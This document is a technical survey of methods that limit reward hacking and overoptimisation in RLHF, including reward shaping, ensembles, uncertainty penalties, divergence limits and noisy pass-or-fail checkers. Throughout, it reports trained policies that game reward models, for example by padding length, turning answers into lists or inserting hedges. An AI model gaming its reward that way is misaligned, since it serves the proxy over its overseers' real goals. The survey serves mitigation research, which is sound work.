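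Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that a bounded reward also limits how far the best policy can move. If the reward lies between 0 and B, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(B/β), so the KL divergence can't exceed a constant times B/β (by this argument, the constant is 1). For PAR with β = 0.005, this limit is 200, far more than most training runs reach, so the bound alone can't explain PAR's results at that setting. Those results must come mostly from the flat part of the curve and the short runs.

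They also work out which bounded reward is best for a fixed KL penalty, assuming the score is correct. Raising an answer's reward shifts probability to it from all the others, which raises the average score only if the answer scores above that average. The best reward is therefore B for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for those below it. The threshold for each prompt is the resulting policy's average score on that prompt. In practice, they replace the step with a smooth sigmoid, so PAR resembles their method with the reference score as the threshold.

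A hard threshold would give the good answer and the exploit in the example the same reward. A transform that never reverses the order of scores cannot give the good answer a higher reward than the exploit.

### How a flat reward slows learning

Where the sigmoid is flat, a higher score adds little reward, whether the improvement is real or false. Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows learning, and they compressed gold scores with a transform that, like the sigmoid, preserves their order. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly if it gives one good answer a much higher reward than everything else.

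If two answers score half a point above and half a point below the reference score, their PAR rewards differ by 0.245. If both scores are 5 points higher, the rewards differ by only 0.007, and their variance is about 1,250 times smaller. By Razin and colleagues' result, the minimum time for a given improvement is then about 11 times longer.

This trade-off is worthwhile only if high scores are unreliable. In the UltraFeedback experiments, the predicted preference probability tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, and less closely beyond that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score difference of only 1.4, where PAR's slope is still 64 percent of its maximum. PAR therefore keeps pushing the policy toward higher scores for some way into the range where the reward model is badly calibrated.

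### Giving equally good answers the same reward

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that the amount of variance in rewards matters less than its source. The policy learns something useful from reward differences between better and worse answers, but when equally good answers get different rewards, it learns to exploit the reward model's quirks. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers.

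One prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, and the reward model Skywork V1 gives correct answers very different scores. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, gets −1.3. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, but Hsieh gets −8.2 and Strýcová −1.7. Robert Farah, a winner of the men's doubles, gets −19.3, which is slightly lower than the score for Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year.

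Ordinary benchmarks mostly miss this problem because they treat one answer in each pair as better. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two probabilities. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability.

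Suppose quality comes in whole steps worth one point of score each, and each answer's score has a fixed error drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The reward model then correctly ranks any two answers of different quality. But for neighbouring levels of quality, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε), so their average is at most 5/6. Rounding each score to the nearest whole step makes both perfect.

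Real reward models don't come with marked steps, so the method has to estimate which scores belong together:

1. It scores each answer four times while randomly switching off 2 percent of the reward model's units. The spread of the scores serves as an estimate of their uncertainty.
2. For each pair of answers to a prompt, it calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a margin Δ, assuming normally distributed errors.
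3. It groups answers so that this probability exceeds a minimum for every pair in a group.
4. It replaces each score with the rank of its group.

For Skywork V1, the margin is 10 points and the minimum probability is 0.8. If each score has a standard deviation of 3, two answers 6 points apart have a probability of 0.83 and can share a group, but two answers 8 points apart have a probability of 0.68 and can't.

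On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, grouping raised specificity for all four reward models tested, but the loss in discriminative ability varied. For Skywork V1, specificity rose from 42 to 53 percent and discriminative ability fell from 99 to 97 percent. For GRM, specificity rose from 41 to 79 percent and discriminative ability fell from 97 to 83 percent.

Viswanathan and colleagues then deliberately built a weakness into a reward model. Most of its training comparisons rewarded following instructions, but 10 or 20 percent rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". At 20 percent, policies trained on the raw score filled their answers with hedges and got worse at following instructions. Grouped rewards limited the hedging and preserved task performance. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well at 10 percent but failed badly at 20 percent.

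They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on four public reward models, using two KL weights and three test sets. Grouped rewards did better than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and were never significantly worse. However, average accuracy in one maths comparison fell from 51.6 to 33.4 percent because one of the three grouped runs failed. The fall didn't count as significant because the standard deviation rose to 28.3 points. Training took 15 percent longer with grouping.

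Unlike PAR, grouping can remove a false preference, but only when the scores are close relative to the margin. An exploit that scores far above everything else forms a group of its own and still gets the highest reward. Switching off units at random measures how uncertain the reward model is about a score, but the model can overrate an answer without being uncertain about it.

### A critic that filters the reward

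Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, leave the faulty reward unchanged and instead modify the critic to try to stop it from learning the reward's errors. The critic compresses its representation of an answer into a noisy summary, and training penalises the information the summary retains, so only details that help enough to predict returns should remain. Additional loss terms from a frozen language-model output layer keep the critic's features tied to the wording of the text.

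This can work because PPO takes much of each token's advantage from the critic's predictions. If padding doesn't change those predictions, most padding tokens get little credit, even if the final score is too high. But the critic still learns from returns that contain the error. A bias towards long answers is easy to predict from the text, so the compression may well keep it.

Zhu and colleagues trained models on service dialogues with a learned reward model. Answers grew much longer under PPO and GRPO but stayed almost the same length under VRPO. At the end of training, the average performance score was 83.8 percent for VRPO, 40.1 percent for PPO and 36.2 percent for GRPO. The paper also reports that VRPO raised the model's score from 85.9 percent before training to 88.1 percent, which suggests that VRPO's score also fell somewhat late in the run.

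Zhu and colleagues also trained on maths and science problems with majority-vote labels, many of them wrong. The table shows average accuracy over seven test sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 34.6% |
| PPO | 20.6% | 34.6% |
| GRPO | 14.4% | 35.2% |
| Dr.GRPO (a GRPO variant) | 23.7% | 36.6% |
| VRPO | 25.1% | 38.1% |

On the weaker model, VRPO beat ordinary PPO by 4.5 points, which is a fairly large gain. Its lead over Dr.GRPO on that model is fragile, because almost all of it comes from AIME 2024, where VRPO solved three more of the 30 competition problems. Across the other six test sets combined, the two methods scored nearly the same.

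## Penalising uncertain rewards and limiting policy change

Pessimism lowers an answer's reward where the reward model is uncertain, so a policy gains less from answers with unreliable scores. Rescaling the scores doesn't do this, because it treats two answers with the same score alike, even if the reward model's training data contained thousands of answers like the first and none like the second. An ordinary preference model outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so developers need another way to estimate it. An early solution was to train several reward models and look at where they disagree.

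### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of such an ensemble into one reward:

- The mean of the scores.
- The minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation.
- The mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

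The table applies these rules to three made-up answers, with λ = 0.5. Suppose that the ordinary answer is really the best.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Exploits one model | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Exploits all five | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

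The mean ranks the second answer above the ordinary one because of a single inflated score. The other two rules correct this mistake, but no rule detects the error on the third answer, because all the models make it.

An ensemble therefore helps only with errors that differ between its members. Averaging the members' scores reduces these errors, just as repeated scoring reduces redrawn noise, but it leaves shared errors unchanged. In the earlier example of best-of-100 selection, where the true reward and the error each had a variance of 1, the true gain was 1.77. Averaging five reward models with independent errors raises the gain to 2.29. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, five models raise it to only 1.98, and no number of models can raise it above 2.05.

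### Ensembles trained on noisy labels

Coste and colleagues used the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. The models differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In one condition, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

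Randomly flipping preference labels shrinks the differences in reward that a reward model can learn. If 25 percent of labels are flipped, an answer that would always win a comparison wins only 75 percent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of log 3, or about 1.1 points, under the Bradley-Terry formula. Errors from the model's random starting values may not shrink along with this lead, so they can make up a larger part of the score.

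The results fit this account. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers and a reward model of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over a typical single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. As the number of answers grew, the gold score never began to fall with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

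Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss in performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

Coste and colleagues tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO training on noisy labels. The variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20 percent when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards answers that some members scored very differently from the rest, and may have overrated.

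### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with reward models trained on human annotations. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times for each task. For a given task, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy on comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

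The reward models gave different scores to the answers that optimisation favours. When one model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs scored that answer much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, but by less. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. In best-of-n selection with the largest models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3 percent of cases. Averaging the scores of five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and using five with different pretraining raised it to 90 percent.

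The rule mattered less than the source of the members. The mean usually did about as well as any other rule, and the minimum did worse overall. However, conservative rules did slightly better on summaries with the smaller reward models. This may help explain why Coste and colleagues saw more benefit from conservative rules, since their main experiments used even smaller models and noisier labels.

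The minimum also has a weakness, because each member's scores have an arbitrary zero point. If one member scores two answers 1 and 2 while another scores them 11 and 12, the minimum is always the first member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues put the members on a common scale by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it. In some runs, the training reward rose while a larger reward model's score for the policy fell. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained differently. A separate judge, PaLM 2, detected more hacking than the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and so probably shared some of their errors. This concern applies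 more strongly to the results of Coste and colleagues, whose gold model also supplied the labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that all the members rewarded:

- Helpful-assistant answers turned into lists. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data had this format, compared with roughly half after training.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries also copied more from the post. The longest sequence of characters found in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, doubled in length.
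- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which removes a common source of factual errors along with useful information.

The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement there isn't evidence that they are right.

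### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging avoids this by combining the parameters of several trained models into a single model of the original size. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes the method as a way to make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar text.

If the models share everything except a linear output layer, averaging the weights gives exactly the average score:

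½(w₁·z + w₂·z) = ½(w₁ + w₂)·z,

where z is the vector of features the models compute from the answer. For models fine-tuned throughout, this holds only approximately, and only if they have stayed close to a common starting point. Models from separate pretraining runs do not meet that condition. Two networks might compute the same two features in opposite order, for instance, and averaging their weights would then blend each feature with the other.

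Weight averaging is therefore poorly suited to the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. They note that others had tried it only on models with shared pretraining. Averaging also produces a single model, so there is no disagreement between models to penalise. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, weight averaging did far better than the raw score but worse than PAR.

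Another way to save computation is to keep several scores but compute them from the same features. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters with three linear output layers. Over 15 passes of PPO, gold reward declined less than it did with a single reward model. However, output layers that use the same features are likely to share many errors. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small trainable additions inside the network, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear output layers.

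### A distribution over rewards

These rules began as heuristics, with little guidance on which one to use or how large λ should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They replace an answer's score with a probability distribution p(r) over its possible rewards. The distribution can come from an ensemble, or from a Bayesian output layer that gives a mean and a variance in one pass. The formula then converts the distribution into the single number that the policy needs for training.

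For the pessimistic version, imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a cost of β for each unit of KL divergence from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To find the minimum, define the distribution

Q*(r) = p(r)·e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)].

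Compared with p, this gives more probability to low rewards. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives r = β log p(r) − β log Q*(r) − β log C. With this in place of r, the terms in log p cancel, and the adversary's total becomes

β·KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when the two distributions are the same, so the adversary's best choice is Q = Q*. This leaves

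r̃ = −β·log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

If the rewards have mean μ and variance σ², and the spread is small compared with β, then E_p[e^(−r/β)] is approximately e^(−μ/β)·(1 + σ²/(2β²)). Since log(1 + x) is close to x for small x,

r̃ ≈ μ − σ²/(2β).

This is exact for a normal distribution. It is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2β). As β grows, the adversary has to stay closer to p, so r̃ approaches the mean. When β approaches zero, the adversary can move freely and r̃ approaches the minimum.

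The next table shows both versions applied to the answer that exploits one of the five reward models. That answer's mean score is 1.2 and its lowest is 0.4.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −8.62 |

The approximation fails at small β, where it falls far below the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the finer shape of a distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent.

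Hahami and colleagues also set the adversary's β equal to the weight of the policy's own KL penalty, which removes λ as a separate setting. This can produce extreme values of λ. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in PPO, which would imply λ = 50, but they reported results with λ = 0.1 and 0.5. At λ = 50, a standard deviation of only 0.2 among the ensemble members' scores would lower an answer's reward by 2 points. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two weights have different roles and needn't be equal. Their paper is purely theoretical, so the proposed default still needs an experimental test.

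The formula also depends on an accurate distribution. If all five members overrate an answer by the same amount, the variance is small and so is the deduction. Hahami and colleagues therefore ask for calibrated uncertainty, and suggest training on graded preferences so that a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference don't get the same label.

### When uncertainty should raise the reward

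The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign. It treats e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer with reward r counts as optimal, after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule gives a policy that multiplies each starting probability by E_p[e^(r/β)]. The corresponding effective reward is

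r̃ = β·log E_p[e^(r/β)] ≈ μ + σ²/(2β).

Uncertainty now raises the reward. The answer that exploits one model would get 2.50 at β = 1, more than double its mean score.

Hahami and colleagues regard the optimistic sign as correct under this definition of optimality when robustness is not a concern. The definition matters because maximising expected reward under the KL penalty gives neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty. That objective is linear in r, so averaging over the uncertainty replaces r with its mean. Optimism helps in practice when trying an uncertain option produces a correction. DISDAIN, for example, rewards an agent for reaching states where its classifiers disagree, and the classifiers then learn from the visit. A frozen reward model never learns from the answers it overrates, so rewarding a policy for finding them would only encourage exploitation.

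### Discounting rewards in uncertain states

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies pessimism to an agent that moves between states. Some states are traps, where the proxy reward is high but the true objective imposes a penalty. An ordinary agent soon learned to exploit the traps and, late in training, visited them up to 16 times per episode.

Measuring the uncertainty did not help by itself. Agents that estimated the reward with several output layers, with or without a measure of human uncertainty, still made 11 to 18 trap visits per episode. When agents also discounted the reward for uncertainty, visits fell to nearly zero by about episode 200. The paper reports a 93.7 percent reduction from the baseline's average in later training.

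An agent that avoids uncertain states because of the discount also forgoes any real reward there. The discount worked here because the traps were in states with high uncertainty. If all the output layers gave a trap too high a reward with little uncertainty, it would get little or no discount.

### A reward built from a few non-negative parts

Pessimism leaves the reward model's errors in place and tries to keep the policy away from them. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead try to stop the reward model from learning the errors when its labels are noisy. They assume that a small number of factors can explain most preferences. Each answer has a list of factor strengths θ, all zero or positive, and each factor has a weight Φ that is the same for every answer. The reward is

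r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Suppose the first factor measures correctness and the second length. A correct, short answer has strengths of 2 and 1, and a poor, long one has 1 and 3. With weights of 1 and 0.8, the long answer scores higher, at 3.4 to 2.8. If training lowers the weight of length to 0.05, the short answer scores higher, at 2.05 to 1.15.

The model learns distributions over the strengths and weights instead of single values. The training objective rewards accurate predictions of the recorded preferences and penalises distributions that differ from a prior, which favours values near zero. A factor therefore keeps a substantial weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Random label errors have no common pattern for a factor to capture, so they should have less influence.

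Duan and colleagues tested this by corrupting 10 to 40 percent of the labels in a set of 40,000 comparisons. With 40 percent corrupted, their reward model was up to 16.7 percent more accurate than an ordinary one, and about as accurate as an ordinary one trained with only 10 to 20 percent corrupted. In a separate test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.12 for their model and 0.49 for the ordinary one.

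These tests measure the reward model, not a policy trained on it. To test a policy, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO on a larger version of their reward model. Two human experts compared its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. On average, they preferred the trained model in 51 percent of cases and the original in 31 percent, with the rest tied. This shows that training helped, but not how much of the improvement came from the new kind of reward model. Accuracy rose on five of eight standard benchmarks and fell on the other three.

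The method should work less well when label errors follow a pattern. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, length helps predict their choices, so the model is likely to keep it as a factor. Duan and colleagues also note that they have not tested the method on long tasks, conversations with many turns or models that use tools.

### Limiting where the policy goes

The methods above all change the reward. A developer can also use a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves, although Gao and colleagues found that this helped no more than stopping training early. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a different measure of movement. They assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a reference policy (usually the starting policy) visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower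 true reward than the reference policy achieves.

Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²],

where w is the ratio between how often the new policy and the reference policy visit a given state and take a given action there. A short calculation shows why this quantity is useful. Put both rewards on a scale where they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation, which has to be positive. The proxy U can then be written in terms of the true reward V as

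U = ρV + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

where Z also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with V. The new policy can raise the average of Z by at most √χ², by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Therefore

average true reward ≥ [average proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)] / ρ.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 4, the lower bound drops to −0.375, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

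KL divergence offers no such guarantee when errors have heavy tails. In the earlier example from catastrophic Goodhart, a policy could raise its average score by 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.15, or only 0.002 if it used rarer and more extreme answers. The chi-squared divergences for these two policies are about 100,000 and 10 million. Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio w, so it is large when a policy makes a very rare answer somewhat less rare, and it grows as the policy moves further into the tail, whereas KL divergence shrinks.

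The other change is to compare how often the policies visit each state, instead of comparing their actions. One unusual action can determine everything that follows, as when a boat turns into a lagoon and stays there. Suppose the reference policy makes that turn in 1 percent of episodes and the new policy always does, but they act identically afterwards. Over an episode of 100 steps, the KL divergence between their actions averages only 0.046 per step, although the new policy spends nearly all its time in states the reference policy rarely visits. For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, the whole answer counts as a single action, so the two comparisons are the same and only the choice of divergence matters.

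Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than a KL penalty on actions in several settings, including RLHF. Their method requires an estimate of how often each policy visits each state, which is difficult in large environments. The guarantee also depends on a correlation that the developer can't measure without the true reward, and it weakens quickly as that correlation falls. Because the penalty keeps the policy close to its reference, it can prevent large improvements as well as large failures.

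### Steering towards flat optima

Distance from the starting policy is only a rough guide to where a reward model can be trusted. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead uses the shape of the training objective, deriving a link between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the optimum the policy reaches. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's parameters hardly affect the proxy reward. An exploit that needs very particular wording might sit at a sharp optimum, where small changes quickly lower the reward.

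One way to favour flat regions is to subtract a penalty for steep slopes:

maximise J(θ) − (c/2)·|∇J(θ)|²,

where θ now stands for the policy's parameters, ∇J is the gradient of the objective and c sets the strength of the penalty. Near the top of a hill with curvature a, the slope at a distance of 0.1 is 0.1a. It is 10 for a sharp peak with a = 100 and 0.1 for a broad one with a = 1, so the sharp peak's penalty is 10,000 times as large. An exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. The method approximates it by finite differences, which means comparing the ordinary gradient at two nearby points.

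In RLHF experiments, smaller gradients were associated with higher reward-model accuracy. The paper also offers implicit gradient regularisation as an explanation for reference resets, which periodically replace the starting policy in the KL penalty with the current one. Explicit gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty in several kinds of training. It led to higher win rates in RLHF as judged by a GPT model, kept policies from concentrating on format in maths tasks with rule-based rewards, and prevented them from hacking a language model that judged maths answers.

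However, flatness does not guarantee accuracy. In Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote experiments, every solution from the collapsed policies earned the full reward, so the gradient was zero and the region was flat, even though the policies no longer performed the task. Broad habits such as writing at length may cause a similar problem, because a policy that writes long answers will still write them after small changes.

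### Giving fragile advantages less weight

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at individual updates and assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. If an error in the reward turns a bad answer's advantage positive, training makes the answer more likely instead of less.

Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would flip an advantage's sign, and gives answers with fragile signs less weight in the update. The calculation is easy to follow for a linear output layer with weights w. If d is the difference between an answer's features and the average features of its group, the advantage before any rescaling is A = w·d. Changing the weights by an amount of length δ changes A by at most δ·|d|, so flipping the sign takes a change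 of at least

|A| / |d|.

An advantage of 0.5 with |d| = 1 keeps its sign under any change smaller than 0.5. With |d| = 10, a change of 0.05 is enough to reverse the sign. An answer with unusual features therefore needs a larger advantage to count fully.

The method needs neither several reward models nor the original preference data. Ono and colleagues report higher win rates and less reward hacking than their baselines on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

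The method in effect checks whether an update would keep its direction under similar reward models, so, like an ensemble, it misses errors that those models share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on reward models from separate pretraining runs, several of these models rewarded lists so strongly that about half of the answers became lists. A small change to the parameters of one such model would probably not reverse its preference for lists, so the advantage of a list would keep its full weight.

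## Pass-or-fail rewards with errors

For many tasks, a checker judges only whether an answer is right, giving a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the mistakes these checkers make. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, often because of notation, as when a model writes 0.5 and the stored solution is 1/2. Language models used as checkers mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

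### Why random errors preserve the order

Let f be the share of wrong answers that pass and m the share of right answers that fail. Suppose for now that nothing about an answer except its correctness affects its chance of passing. A wrong answer then earns f on average, and a right one earns 1 − m. If the true reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, a single formula covers both:

expected reward = f + (1 − f − m) × true reward.

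With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a right one earns 0.8. A policy that is right half the time therefore averages 0.45, and one that is right 60 percent of the time averages 0.52. The errors shift and compress every policy's average reward in the same way, so the better policy still earns more even though the errors don't average to zero.

Right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones as long as f + m is below 1. At exactly 1 they earn the same, and above 1 wrong answers earn more. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as a competition between right and wrong ways of solving a problem. It predicts a sharp change at f + m = 1, with wrong solutions dying out below that point and taking over above it.

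### A correction that GRPO cancels

A developer who knows f and m can solve the formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − f) / (1 − f − m).

In the example, a pass now counts as 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and a fail as −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. A right answer passes 80 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. The average for a wrong answer is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These averages match the true rewards exactly, but individual rewards become noisier as f + m approaches 1. With f = m = 0.4, a pass counts as 3 and a fail as −2, so a right answer gets −2 in 40 percent of cases.

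Wang, Liu and Li applied this correction to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (released in 2018, published in 2020), following work by Natarajan and colleagues on mislabelled training data. Their version also handles more than two reward levels. A table gives the probability that each true level is observed as each possible level, and the corrected values are chosen so that their average for each true level equals that level. For continuous rewards, they first sort the values into bins. Finer bins lose less information but leave more probabilities to estimate. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards and to errors that change which policy is best.

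Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that GRPO cancels the correction entirely. Subtracting f from every reward lowers the group's mean by f, and dividing by 1 − f − m scales the standard deviation by the same factor as the rewards, so both changes disappear when GRPO normalizes them. If one answer in a group of four passes, the advantages are the same whether a pass and a fail count as 1 and 0 or as 1.286 and −0.143.

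The errors still affect GRPO, because they change how often answers pass. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that they multiply the average update on a problem by

(1 − f − m) × (standard deviation of true rewards) / (standard deviation of observed rewards).

Checker errors keep the direction of the update on each problem but shrink it more on some problems than on others. On a problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time, a checker with f = 0.3 and m = 0 leaves 32 percent of the error-free update, because the many false positives inflate the observed standard deviation. A checker with f = 0 and m = 0.3 leaves 83 percent. On a problem that the model solves 95 percent of the time, the two figures swap.

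This may help explain a result from code-generation experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe. Training without errors reached a score of 20.8. With f + m fixed at 0.7, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

### How much flipping a model tolerates

Models have learned well in some experiments with randomly flipped rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40 percent of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on maths. Its accuracy rose from 5 to 72 percent, compared with 75 percent without flips. Here f and m are both 0.4, so right answers keep a fifth of their lead over wrong ones. The model didn't learn at 50 percent flips, where the formula gives right answers no lead.

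Tolerance for flipped rewards depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30 percent of rewards flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues also got Qwen-2.5-7B above 70 percent by rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking the answer. Apparently the model could already do much of the maths, and training mostly made it reason step by step more often.

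The effect of flipped rewards also depends on how the flips are distributed within GRPO groups. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all answers to a question together. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, flipping up to 15 percent of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10 percent of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that when all answers in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group gives every answer a reward of 1, so all advantages stay at zero. Flipping just one reward in a group of eight gives that wrong answer an advantage of 2.65.

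With a KL penalty, random errors can also lower the final accuracy, however long training lasts. Suppose a model starts out solving a problem 20 percent of the time, and the penalty weight β is 0.5. With the exact reward, the best policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/0.5), which raises the success rate to 65 percent. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, right answers receive on average only 0.7 more reward than wrong ones, so the odds are multiplied by e^(0.7/0.5) and the success rate reaches only 50 percent. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO.

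### Gains from random rewards

If a coin toss decides each reward, f and m are both 0.5, and the formula predicts no learning. Yet Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

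Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which caps the ratio by which an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already does most often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, which tends to help it with maths, so strengthening this habit raises its accuracy.

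Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that the model may have already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Other researchers calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a signal, and also report gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards with clipping mainly change how spread out the model's choices are.

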